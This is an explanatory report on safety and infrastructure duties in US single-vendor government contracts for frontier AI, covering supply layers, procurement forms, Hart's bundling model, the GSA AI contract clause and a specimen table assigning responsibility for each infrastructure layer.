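# Safety and infrastructure obligations in single-vendor government contracts for frontier AI

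## The parties, the technical layers and the contract terms

Governments buy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, from the handful of companies that build them. Civil servants use the models to draft letters, summarise case files, translate text and write software. Defence departments also use them to analyse intelligence. An authority that depends on one AI provider for such a service has a single-vendor contract. It may have agreed to exclusivity in writing (formal exclusivity) or have no substitute in place (exclusivity in practice). Either way, someone has to decide what counts as safe behaviour by the model, how well the service must run, and who is responsible for the data centres, cloud hosting and security systems it relies on.

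Most of the documented cases are American. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. Agencies and companies publish few of the contracts in full, so outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account of a term or on a press report.

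The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise contracts they have already signed. In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) found that some agencies were still using the old term. A contract from August 2026 and one from November may therefore use different names for the same product.

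### From a civil servant's screen to the model and back

A caseworker in a federal benefits office might use Claude for Government, a version of Claude that the AI company Anthropic sells to American public bodies. She signs in and types a question into an application on her laptop. The question leaves the agency's network and enters a computing environment that Anthropic keeps for government users. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, that environment is inside the security boundary of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to defence and civil agencies.

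Palantir's platform, FedStart, runs on another company's cloud. When the companies announced the arrangement in April 2025, in Business Wire's *Anthropic Joins Palantir’s FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*, the host was Google, so the buildings and chips were Google's. Google Cloud named Anthropic as the first software company to use FedStart on Google Cloud.

The model computes an answer on those chips. The AI company usually runs vendor-run safeguards around such a model, meaning filters, monitoring and access controls that may block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own safeguards a "safety stack". The answer then travels back through the same layers to the caseworker's screen. Four organisations, including her own, have handled the question, and she probably doesn't know that the other three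 were involved.

| Layer | What it does for the request | Who typically runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data centre | Supplies electricity, cooling and a secure building | A cloud company or a specialist landlord, on power from a utility | Google, beneath Claude for Government |
| Chips | Compute the answer | The cloud company that owns or leases them | Google, in the same arrangement |
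| Cloud host | Provides computing, storage and networking | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Google Cloud, with Palantir's platform on top |
| Security authorisation | Confirms that the hosting environment meets a set standard | The host or platform company obtains it from the government | Palantir's, for Claude for Government |
| Model | Produces the answer | The AI developer, or a cloud company that offers the developer's model | Claude |
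| Vendor-run safeguards | Filter, monitor and restrict use | The AI developer | OpenAI's safety stack |
| Application | Takes the question and displays the answer | The developer, an integrator or the agency | The Claude desktop app |
| Agency network | Connects the user and checks her identity | The agency's IT department or its contractor | The agency's sign-on system |

Unlike the other layers, security authorisation is an official approval, not a piece of equipment. FedRAMP is the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use at set security levels, including Moderate and High. The Defense Department has its own scale, the Impact Levels, on which level 6 covers secret material. Both apply to cloud services, as Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) explains, and a model is only a software component inside such a service. The approvals therefore depend on how an agency accesses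 Claude. Amazon's government cloud has FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5 approval, Claude for Government has only FedRAMP High, and Anthropic's own commercial API has neither.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) lists a Palantir cloud service as the holder of Claude for Government's approval. An agency can therefore sign with Anthropic, be satisfied with its model, and still lose its authorised service if Anthropic and Palantir stop working together.

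### Three routes to an agency

An agency can get a model directly from its developer. Since April 2026, OpenAI has offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise and the API through which other software calls its models, under its own FedRAMP Moderate authorisation (OpenAI, 2026). *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes ChatGPT Enterprise as a product that OpenAI owns and manages for the customer. This is the simplest chain of responsibility on offer, but the agency still keeps some of the work. The security documents that OpenAI gives agencies include a statement of how the two share responsibility.

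In a "direct" arrangement, the technology comes straight from the developer, but the agency's contract may be with a reseller. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also sell through Carahsoft, a reseller that already holds government contracts. According to the public contract summary cited in Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, the Federal Communications Commission placed a $1 order with Carahsoft when it restarted a trial of Claude in July 2026. Carahsoft was therefore the commission's contractor, although it had neither built nor hosted the model.

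On the cloud route, the agency uses the model as one of a cloud company's services. Amazon's version is Bedrock, a platform that offers models from several developers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI brings frontier AI to existing AWS environments* (2026), Amazon supplies infrastructure, security, governance and identity checks for AI agents, while OpenAI supplies the models and the software that steers them. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic sends agencies to Amazon for prices and commitments. The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services* notes that usage of OpenAI's models counts towards a customer's existing Amazon contract. The agency's contract is therefore with Amazon, and it may well predate the agency's interest in frontier AI.

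A variant of the cloud route gives the agency much more responsibility. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* announced an application that agencies install in their own Microsoft cloud, where they manage security and compliance themselves. OpenAI's usage policies still apply. If the application goes down, Microsoft, OpenAI or the agency's own staff may be at fault.

The third route runs through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' technology into its own product. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman, gives the best-known case, in which Claude reached classified military networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and analysis product. The integrator signs a contract with the government, but its separate commercial agreement with the developer may govern how the model is used. The government is not a party to that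 agreement and may have no rights under it. Developers can work through integrators for a long time before they contract directly. Claude had been in use in federal contracting since 2024, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation*, but Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Defense Department only in 2025.

Civil agencies also acquire AI through integrators, in more routine purchases. GAO describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot that the vendor had added on its own initiative. GSA had written no requirement for a chatbot, and GAO warns that an agency in that position may have no AI terms to rely on when costs rise or the model becomes less reliable.

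### The vocabulary of the contract

A safety obligation is a contractual duty about how the model behaves, or how the vendor tests, changes or monitors it. One might read: *The contractor shall test each new version of the model on the agency's own questions and report the results before staff can use it.* An infrastructure obligation concerns the power, data centres, chips, cloud hosting, networks or security systems on which the model runs. One might read: *The contractor shall run the service only from cloud regions that hold a FedRAMP High authorisation.* The two can overlap. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is a safeguard, but it runs on a server, and if the server fails, the agency may be left with an unfiltered model or no model.

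The service level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that sets measurable performance targets and the remedy for missing them. The usual measure is availability, the share of time in which a service works as specified. For example, a contract may say: *The service shall be available for 99.9 per cent of each calendar month.* That allows about 43 minutes of failure in a thirty-day month. A service credit reduces the bill when the vendor misses a target: *If availability falls below 99.9 per cent, the contractor shall take 10 per cent off that month's charges.* The credit's value depends on the price, so a 10 per cent credit on a $1 order is worth ten cents.

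The prime contractor is the company that signs with the government and is responsible to it for its subcontractors' work: *The contractor is responsible for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own.* In the examples above, the prime contractor could be OpenAI, Carahsoft, Amazon or Palantir. A flow-down is a duty in the main contract that the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors: *The contractor shall include this paragraph in every subcontract under which another firm handles the agency's data.* GSA relies on flow-downs in clause 552.239-7001 (the "GSA clause"), its terms on data in large language models, in effect since 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that this clause may make a contractor responsible even for a model it does not control.

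An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for every legal purpose, including those the vendor's usage policy forbids. Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the buyer stays on terms a new buyer would reject. The main contractual defence against lock-in is portability, the ability to move data, settings and workflows to another provider in usable form.

### Contract forms

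Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts, which provides standard clauses, a choice of pricing methods and a procedure for disputes. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the agency pays a set sum. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it pays the contractor's costs, which suits work that nobody can yet price. Unlike a private customer, the government can end a contract for its own convenience and can usually require a contractor who disagrees with an instruction to keep working and claim money later. The FAR is being rewritten. By September 2026, the FAR Council, which maintains it, had proposed eight of twelve new rules, and nearly all agencies were already using its interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Under one proposal, agencies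 could buy metered services such as cloud computing as fixed-price purchases, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). This bears directly on AI, which vendors often sell by the amount used.

An other transaction (OT) agreement is a US contract form outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the parties negotiate most of its terms and dispute procedures. Congress has allowed certain agencies to use it, and the Defense Department does so for research, prototypes and the production that follows them. In July 2025 the department made OT agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Companies new to government work like the form because it spares them federal accounting rules and gives them more room to bargain over intellectual property. GAO's earlier audits found a risk of less accountability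 and transparency. Gaps in an OT agreement also matter more than gaps in a FAR contract, because there are no default clauses to fill them. Outsiders cannot always tell which form a deal takes. Tillipman observes that OpenAI did not identify the legal form when it announced its Pentagon deal in early 2026.

Government-wide price agreements work more like a catalogue. GSA negotiates prices and basic terms once, and other agencies place orders. Its OneGov programme, which began in April 2025, does this with technology companies, and by that August GSA had reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ordering this way is quick, but the agency accepts terms it did not negotiate. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO they had used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool for disaster planning because a new one would have missed their deadlines. They then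 found they could not make the vendor test the tool after the award. The pressure to buy this way is growing. Under the rules that Wiley describes, agencies would have to use designated government-wide contracts first and get a senior official's approval for exceptions.

Whichever form it uses, an agency may buy AI as a product, which it installs and runs, or as a service, which the vendor runs for it. Most of the 44 contracts and agreements that GAO examined were for services. GAO chose them for variety and does not treat them as representative, but buying a service makes sense for frontier models, which few agencies could host alone. The service also includes the infrastructure, so the agency may never have to ask who owns it.

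### How an authority ends up with one vendor

The clearest case is formal exclusivity, in which the authority agrees to buy a service from only one company. A sole-source award, which an agency makes without competition and must justify, can have the same effect while it lasts. So can a bridge contract, a short extension for the current supplier while the agency prepares a competition. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services used that label for the six-month award to Anthropic that it planned in October 2026.

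Security clearance can limit an agency to one vendor without anyone deciding to exclude the others, so no agency has had to record a reason for the exclusion. Tillipman calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company on US classified networks. The first company there has no frontier rival until a second gains approval, so officials on those networks may have only one model available while several compete elsewhere. Approval is slow and piecemeal. Anthropic says that Amazon authorises each Claude model separately for its government cloud. Claude for Government had reached only a pilot stage for classified work by late 2026.

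Where an agency does decide to skip competition under the FAR, it needs one of seven legal grounds, which the FAR Council sets out in its interim text, *FAR Overhaul*:

1. Only one responsible source exists, and no other type of product or service will meet the need.
2. The need is so urgent that the government would suffer serious injury from the delay. A contract on this ground may normally last no more than a year.
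3. The award keeps a supplier available for a national emergency, maintains an essential research capability, or obtains an expert for litigation.
4. An international agreement, or a foreign government that is paying, dictates the source.
5. A statute authorises or requires the purchase from a particular source.
6. Disclosing the need to more bidders would compromise national security.
7. The head of the agency finds that competition would be against the public interest, and notifies Congress at least 30 days before the award.

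Poor planning and worry about running out of budget are expressly not grounds. For AI, the first ground matters most, and it is easy to misuse because every leading commercial model is proprietary and each can be licensed by only one company. Under the codified rule, *6.302-1 Only one responsible source and no other supplies or services* (2026), exclusive rights do not by themselves justify a sole-source award. The FAR Council dropped that statement from its shorter interim text but kept the underlying test, so an agency still has to show that no other company's model would meet its needs.

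For most of these grounds, the agency must write a justification that includes its market research and any steps it may take to remove barriers to competition next time. It must normally publish the justification within 14 days of the award. The contracting officer alone can approve awards of up to $900,000. Above $90 million, or $150 million at the Defense Department, the senior procurement executive decides. Scrutiny therefore rises with price, but companies have offered frontier AI to agencies for a dollar, so an agency's dependence on a vendor can begin with an award that receives the least scrutiny. OT agreements fall outside this part of the FAR.

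None of these forms or grounds requires the buyer to examine much of the infrastructure beneath the application. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often consider the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it afterwards. Contract drafters can make the same mistake, setting limits on the model's behaviour and a target of 99.9 per cent availability without specifying whose data centre, cloud or security authorisation supports either. Yet the layers affect one another. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that OpenAI's control over where its model runs may restrain the Pentagon more than the written prohibitions that Anthropic had sought. If an agency sets the safety and service levels it wants, must it also specify who is responsible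 for the infrastructure?

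## The case for making one contractor answer for the whole service

One view is that the authority should specify the results it wants and leave the rest to the prime contractor. The contract might state how often the service must work, how fast it must respond and which uses of the data are forbidden. The contractor then chooses the cloud, the chips and the data centre, and is liable if the service falls short, whichever layer failed.

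A single contract makes it easier for an agency to claim for an outage. Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office finds Claude for Government down for a whole morning. The fault may lie in Google's data centre, Palantir's platform or Anthropic's software. If the agency had separate contracts for these, each company would have a reason to blame the others, and the agency would have to prove who was at fault from logs it doesn't hold. With a single contract, it claims against the prime contractor, which can try to recover the money from the supplier at fault. The companies still have to argue about the cause, but they understand the system and have the records.

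Not specifying the infrastructure in the contract also lets the contractor improve it. AI companies keep changing chips, moving work between data centres and rewriting the software that runs their models. If the contract specified a chip or a building, changing either would require an amendment, which could delay changes that made the service cheaper or faster.

The last reason for making one contractor responsible for the whole service is that an agency usually knows far more about what its caseworkers need than about how many data centres it takes to provide it. But this lack of technical knowledge can also hurt the agency under a contract for results, because it may not notice when the contractor has saved money in a way that makes the answers worse.

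### What Hart's model predicts

The economist Oliver Hart studied this trade-off in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003), which compares two ways for a government to obtain a prison. Under conventional provision, the government pays one firm to build the prison and later auctions the job of running it. Under a public-private partnership, one firm takes on both jobs, though it may hire a subcontractor to run the prison. Hart calls the second arrangement bundling. In both, the contract sets a basic standard but is incomplete, so the builder can do much that the contract neither requires nor forbids.

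The builder has two kinds of investment to choose from. The first, *i*, makes the prison both better and cheaper to run, as a more pleasant and airier building might. The second, *e*, makes it cheaper to run but worse. Hart's example is an electric fence, which reduces the number of guards but may not be what the government had in mind. The benefit to society, *B*, and the running cost, *C*, are then:

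B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e)

C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and running cost of the basic prison. The good investment, *i*, raises quality by β(*i*) and lowers the running cost by γ(*i*). The corner-cutting investment, *e*, lowers quality by b(*e*) and the running cost by c(*e*). Society does best when B − C − *i* − *e* is as large as possible. Hart assumes corner-cutting always costs society more than it saves, so the ideal amount of *e* is zero.

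A builder who will not run the prison receives a fixed price and none of the later savings, so he spends nothing on either investment. If he will also run it, he keeps the savings, so he spends on each investment until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar (γ′(i) = 1 and c′(e) = 1 in Hart's notation). He therefore makes more of the good investment than the separate builder would, but less than society would want, because he ignores quality. He also makes more of the other investment, which saves money by lowering quality.

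In a hypothetical example, the good investment costs 10, saves 15 in running costs and adds 5 in quality, for a net gain of 10. The corner cut costs 5, saves 8 in running costs and reduces quality by 20, for a net loss of 17.

| Arrangement | Good investment | Corner cut | Net value to government and contractor together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | No | No | 0 |
| Bundled contract, quality not enforceable | Yes | Yes | −7 |
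| Bundled contract, quality enforceable | Yes | No | +10 |

The bundled contractor gains 5 from the good investment and 3 from cutting the corner, so without enforcement it does both. If the agency catches every case, any penalty above 3 is enough to deter the corner-cutting, even though the full harm is 20. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30.

The example agrees with Hart's results but simplifies them. Hart's contractor chooses how much to invest, while the example makes investment all-or-nothing, which hides the fact that a bundled contractor still underinvests in quality. Hart, for his part, discusses enforceable quality in words but doesn't include it in his equations. He also assumes that builders compete for the contract, which pushes the price down to cost and passes the savings to the government. A single AI vendor with no rival may be able to keep those savings.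 In the second row of the table, it would then keep 8 while the agency lost 15 in quality.

According to Hart, bundling works well when the government can define the quality of the service but not of the building, and separate contracts work well in the opposite case. If the agency in the example could write the good investment into a building contract, it would also get +10, because the builder would have to make the investment and would have no reason to cut the corner. Hart suggests, while calling this speculative, that prisons and schools suit separate contracts and that hospitals may suit bundled ones.

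Frontier AI resembles the hospital in some respects and the prison in others. An agency can measure whether a service responds and how long it takes, but will find it much harder to tell whether answers about benefit rules became slightly worse after the vendor switched to a smaller model to save computing time. The theoretical model therefore supports a bundled contract for availability, but predicts trouble if the same contract leaves safety or the quality of answers vague.

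Hart also gives a reason to specify some of the infrastructure. He warns in a footnote that if the government specifies the service but omits the details of the building, the builder may skip good investments that an ordinary specification would have required. Supporters of partnerships often consider omitting those details an advantage. A backup data centre, for example, might cost 10, save the contractor 4 and add 15 in quality. It would be worth 9 overall, but the contractor would lose 6 by building it. The agency would get the backup only if it required one or made outages cost the contractor more than 6.

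The argument also holds only if the prime contractor can influence the investments. Making a reseller such as Carahsoft liable gives the agency someone to claim against. But the reseller can improve the service only by pressing its suppliers, and a developer with much larger customers may ignore the reseller.

### How GSA divided responsibility, from March to September 2026

The GSA clause is the fullest attempt so far to write this kind of responsibility into American government contracts for AI. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* described even the first draft as the most comprehensive effort yet to define contractors' duties. GSA published that draft on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised one on 17 June. At a listening session in July, officials asked for specific changes that GSA could act on, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. GSA received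 more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text on 28 September.

It did so as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. GSA says it will follow this with a formal rulemaking and another round of public comment. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies order.

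The table compares the main terms across the three versions. The March column comes from the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June and September columns come mainly from a comparison of the two texts, published by Mondaq (2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model (LLM) will process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
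| Duty over other companies' work | Contractor is responsible for any service provider's compliance | Due diligence over companies in four defined roles | Best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors |
| Flow-down | No set form | A companion clause for each role | To subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Conflict with commercial terms | GSA clause prevails | GSA clause prevails | GSA clause prevails, subject to law and mandatory contract clauses |
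| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the contract's LLM that may affect government data |

GSA narrowed the scope most between June and September. The June draft might have covered a contractor that used an LLM to sort its own correspondence with an agency, because the LLM would have processed government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected that processing government data was too broad a trigger. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted the duties to depend on how much government data was involved and how sensitive it was.

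GSA chose a yes-or-no test for whether its final clause applies. The clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses the LLM only for internal work or if the LLM is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The test spares many firms a pointless burden, but it may leave a gap that GAO had already found. The unrequested chatbot in GSA's building-maintenance software was arguably incidental. A contract like that could still have no AI terms unless an official noticed the chatbot and kept the clause.

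### Responsibility for a model the contractor does not control

GSA's March draft came closest to making one contractor answer for the whole service. A contractor that supplied or used another company's AI system would have been responsible for that company's compliance with the clause, so the agency would have had one company to pursue however long the supply chain was. The draft defined a "service provider" as anyone who directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the system without being a party to the contract, subcontractor or not.

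Integrators objected that they could not make such a promise. An integrator may run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, on its own servers. The developer then never sees the agency's questions and may not know that the contract exists. The developer has no reason to sign anything, yet the March draft would have made the integrator liable for the developer's conduct.

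In June, GSA tried to settle the matter by sorting companies into four roles (LLM developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers) and drafting a separate clause for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the duties would reach companies throughout the supply chain, including some that were not parties to the main contract. Prime contractors would have had to carry out due diligence on companies in all four roles. They would also have had to report known breaches within 72 hours, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

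That left the integrator with the same problem in a more complicated form. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but objected in August that the flow-down to open-weight developers was unworkable (PSC, 2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quoted Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, proposing a different principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

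The final clause largely adopts that principle. GSA dropped the companion clauses and the definitions of the four roles, although Mondaq points out that the text still mentions the roles. Flow-down now depends on what a subcontractor does. It applies to companies that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data. GSA took these categories from a risk-management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

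A developer that publishes a model and never handles an agency's data therefore has nothing to sign. Some difficulties with such models remain, because GSA's exemption from the rules on foreign ownership and control does not cover open-weight models, as FedScoop reported. Prime contractors need not pass those rules on to suppliers of open-source components or of fully open models, whose code, training data and parameters are all public.

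The clause also covers companies further down the technical layers only if they handle the data. A cloud company that stores the caseworker's questions while running the model is probably covered. The data centre's landlord and the electricity utility almost certainly are not, since neither handles her data. Either could stop the service for a day without breaching the clause.

GSA also softened the prime contractor's obligations. The March version would have made the contractor responsible, without qualification, for a service provider's compliance. The final text requires it to use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors, and to be able to show the flow-downs, the subcontractors' written assurances and a record of its checks. Legal 500 reads the final text as still making the contractor responsible for third-party models.

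The difference would matter if a developer trained a model on an agency's data despite a contract that forbade it. Under the March wording, the agency could have held the integrator liable by showing only that the developer had done it. Under the final wording, the integrator could argue that it chose the developer carefully, obtained the right promises and did all that GSA required. A court or appeals board may well reject that defence, but the agency would still have to contest it, which a single point of responsibility was meant to prevent. GSA had good reason to make the change, because if no integrator could honour the guarantee, the firms that signed would mostly be those that had not read it or did not expect the government to enforce it.

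### Government-only terms and the pool of suppliers

Commercial AI companies sell on their own standard terms, which GSA's clause overrides. The March draft placed the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first when parts of a federal commercial contract conflict. The final version adds that the clause supplements the standard federal terms rather than replacing them. The clause still prevails over the contractor's own policies and licences, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button.

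Making one contractor answer for the whole service protects an agency from conditions it never negotiated, but the contractor may depend on a developer whose terms conflict with the agency's. Suppose the developer's standard terms allow it to use customers' questions to improve its models, which the GSA clause forbids unless the contract authorises it. The agency can rely on the clause against the prime contractor, but the developer has not signed the agency's contract, and its own terms still govern its dealings with the prime contractor. The prime contractor must persuade the developer to accept the government's terms, find another model or give up the sale.

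Trade associations argued that many companies would stop selling to the government. In April, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that needless burdens could drive firms out and leave agencies less secure. The Business Software Alliance (2026) predicted that the June draft would limit federal access to the most advanced AI. PSC wanted GSA to phase in the duties and reduce compliance costs that would burden some firms more than others.

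These groups represent sellers, who would prefer lighter terms in any case, and they offered predictions instead of counts of lost bidders. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters more when an agency already depends on one vendor. Hart's contractors pass on their savings because they have to compete. If government-only terms leave one willing supplier, that supplier can charge for the added risk and also keep the savings.

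GSA accepted much of the criticism. It replaced March's ban on foreign AI components with a duty to use American systems as much as possible and to disclose changes made for foreign governments. Contractors also keep ownership of technology they developed before the contract, even if they improve it while doing the work. Cloud hosts, security firms and technical-support companies may access government data, but only as far as the contract requires. GSA kept the rule that its terms take precedence over commercial terms, and Mondaq expects the industry to keep objecting.

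Reactions to the final text were warmer. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged many improvements but still saw terms that could keep companies out. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the clause gave agencies a stronger basis for protecting their data. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, which is too short for bidding figures to show who was right.

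Civil-society groups worried more about how the government would use vague standards. The drafts had required models to follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA replaced most of that language with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government kept a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what those words meant and feared that officials could use them to reject a company over its views. Anex-Ries had a similar concern about the new accuracy standard. Both worried that the government could take advantage of what the contract leaves undefined, as Hart's contractor does.

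### Incident notices and the missing service level

Under the incident rule, an integrator depends heavily on its suppliers. The contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until it is resolved. The developer or cloud host will often know first, so Legal 500 advises contractors to set up escalation procedures with their providers. A prime contractor would be wise to require notice within, say, a day, so that it has time to check the facts. A separate 72-hour limit applies to material violations of the clause. It starts only when the contractor actually knows of the violation, which protects a firm whose supplier has not told it about one.

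GSA eased the reporting requirements in the final rule. The June wording could have required a report about a supplier's incident that never involved government data. The final version requires a report only if an incident may affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Contractors on FedRAMP-authorised systems can also reuse the reports they already file, if these contain substantially the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time.

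The word "availability" in that rule refers to government data, and it triggers a report rather than setting a service level. The 72-hour limit is a hundred times the 43 minutes of downtime a month that a 99.9 per cent target allows. An ordinary power failure might not count as a security incident.

The March draft contains no availability target, service credits, maximum response time or deadline for restoring a failed service. Its infrastructure duties protect data by requiring contractors to keep it on agreed premises or authorised services, separate it from other customers' data and guard it against intruders. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports similar duties in the final clause, with FedRAMP-authorised services as the usual alternative to agreed premises. Neither MeriTalk nor the legal analyses by Wiley, Mondaq and Legal 500 mention an availability target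 in the final text, or any duty to provide spare capacity, backup power or a second data centre. On those accounts, a contractor could comply with the whole clause even if its service failed regularly.

GSA's general terms for commercial purchases help a little. Under the version approved in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a supplier may not suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. The supplier also needs the government's agreement before changing its terms in a way that lowers the overall level of service. These terms protect only the service level that the agency has already negotiated.

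The GSA clause lets an agency hold one company responsible for its data, but it mostly doesn't specify the results that the case for a single contractor depends on. An agency can add a service-level agreement (SLA) to its own order. To write a good one, it has to decide how much downtime its staff can tolerate, how to measure that downtime and how large a penalty would change the contractor's behaviour. An agency that chose a single contractor because it lacked technical expertise will still need some to make these decisions.

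## The case for assigning each layer of infrastructure in writing

The opposite view is that a promise of safe answers or reliable service means little unless the contract also names who runs, secures, pays for and restores each layer of infrastructure beneath the model. Its supporters can accept a prime contractor that is responsible for everything, as long as the contract lists what that includes.

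### Why a general promise may not be enough

If a contract assigns a duty to nobody, probably nobody will perform it. Suppose the power fails at the data centre behind the benefits office's service, and the work should move to a second site. The data centre's owner thinks moving it is the cloud company's job. The cloud company moves work only for customers who have paid for a second site, and the developer hasn't paid because it assumed the standard service included one. Each company has met the terms of its own contract, but the caseworker has no service. The agency may get a credit from the prime contractor, but the work still has no second site to move to. If the parties had been required to fill in a line headed "second site", they would have found the gap before signing.

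The law does not reliably fill such gaps. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) say that how the EU's AI Act divides responsibility among providers, deployers, integrators and subcontractors still needs careful interpretation. They also warn that a customer may be unable to get complete information from a vendor because of intellectual property, security restrictions or weak contractual rights. An agency that first asks for records after a failure may well be refused for the same reasons.

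The agency also has trouble holding the companies at fault responsible. It can normally enforce a contract only against the company that signed it, so if a reseller signs, the agency can't enforce the contract against the developer, the cloud company or the data centre's owner. Flow-down clauses, which pass contract terms on to subcontractors, bind a subcontractor to the prime contractor, not to the agency, and those in the GSA clause cover only companies that handle government data. Road and power station projects often use a direct agreement, in which an important subcontractor promises the public buyer that it will keep working if the prime contractor defaults. An agency can ask for one only if it knows who the subcontractors are.

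The last reason for written duties is that penalties are weak in a single-vendor contract. With no substitute, the agency can hardly terminate, and the vendor knows it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, available on EUR-Lex) addresses the same problem with banks' technology suppliers. Regulators may make a bank suspend its use of a critical supplier only as a last resort, and they must consider whether the suspension would itself interrupt the bank's business. A written duty to show the results of a generator test every quarter lets the agency learn of a fault while there is still time to repair it. But an agency that depends too heavily on its vendor to punish it for an outage will have the same difficulty with a missing test report, so the duty is more useful for early warning than for enforcement.

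### A specimen responsibility table

In the specimen below, the benefits agency signs with the model's developer as prime contractor. The developer rents servers from a cloud company, which leases space from a data-centre owner. A real contract would name the companies.

An asterisk marks the four rows that drafters seem most likely to leave blank. This judgement is based on standard terms rather than a count of contracts. Those terms focus on protecting the government's data, and these rows mostly concern other things.

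| Layer | Who operates it | Who pays | Evidence owed to the agency | Who acts first when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and grid power | Data-centre owner | Developer, within its price | Monthly record of power interruptions | Data-centre owner |
| Emergency power * | Data-centre owner | Agency, as a separate item | Quarterly generator test at full load | Data-centre owner starts the generators; cloud company prepares to move the work |
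| Chips and cloud hosting at normal load | Cloud company | Developer | Monthly report on failures and response times | Cloud company |
| Computing capacity at peak demand * | Cloud company | Agency, as a reservation fee | Proof of the reservation, and a load test before each known peak | Developer serves urgent questions first, in an order the agency has set |
| Security certification | Developer | Developer | Current security records and a list of outside services | Developer repairs the fault; agency decides whether staff may carry on |
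| Model and safeguards | Developer | Developer | Test results for each new version | Developer restores the previous version |
| Model-weight security * | Developer controls the files; cloud company controls the machines | Developer | Yearly outside test, and a log of who had access | Developer cuts off access and tells the agency the same day |
| Staff with clearances * | Developer | Developer pays the staff; agency pays for vetting | Monthly rota of cleared engineers | Developer calls in a named deputy |
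| Sign-on, settings and administrator accounts | Agency | Agency | None; the agency keeps its own log | Agency's IT department |

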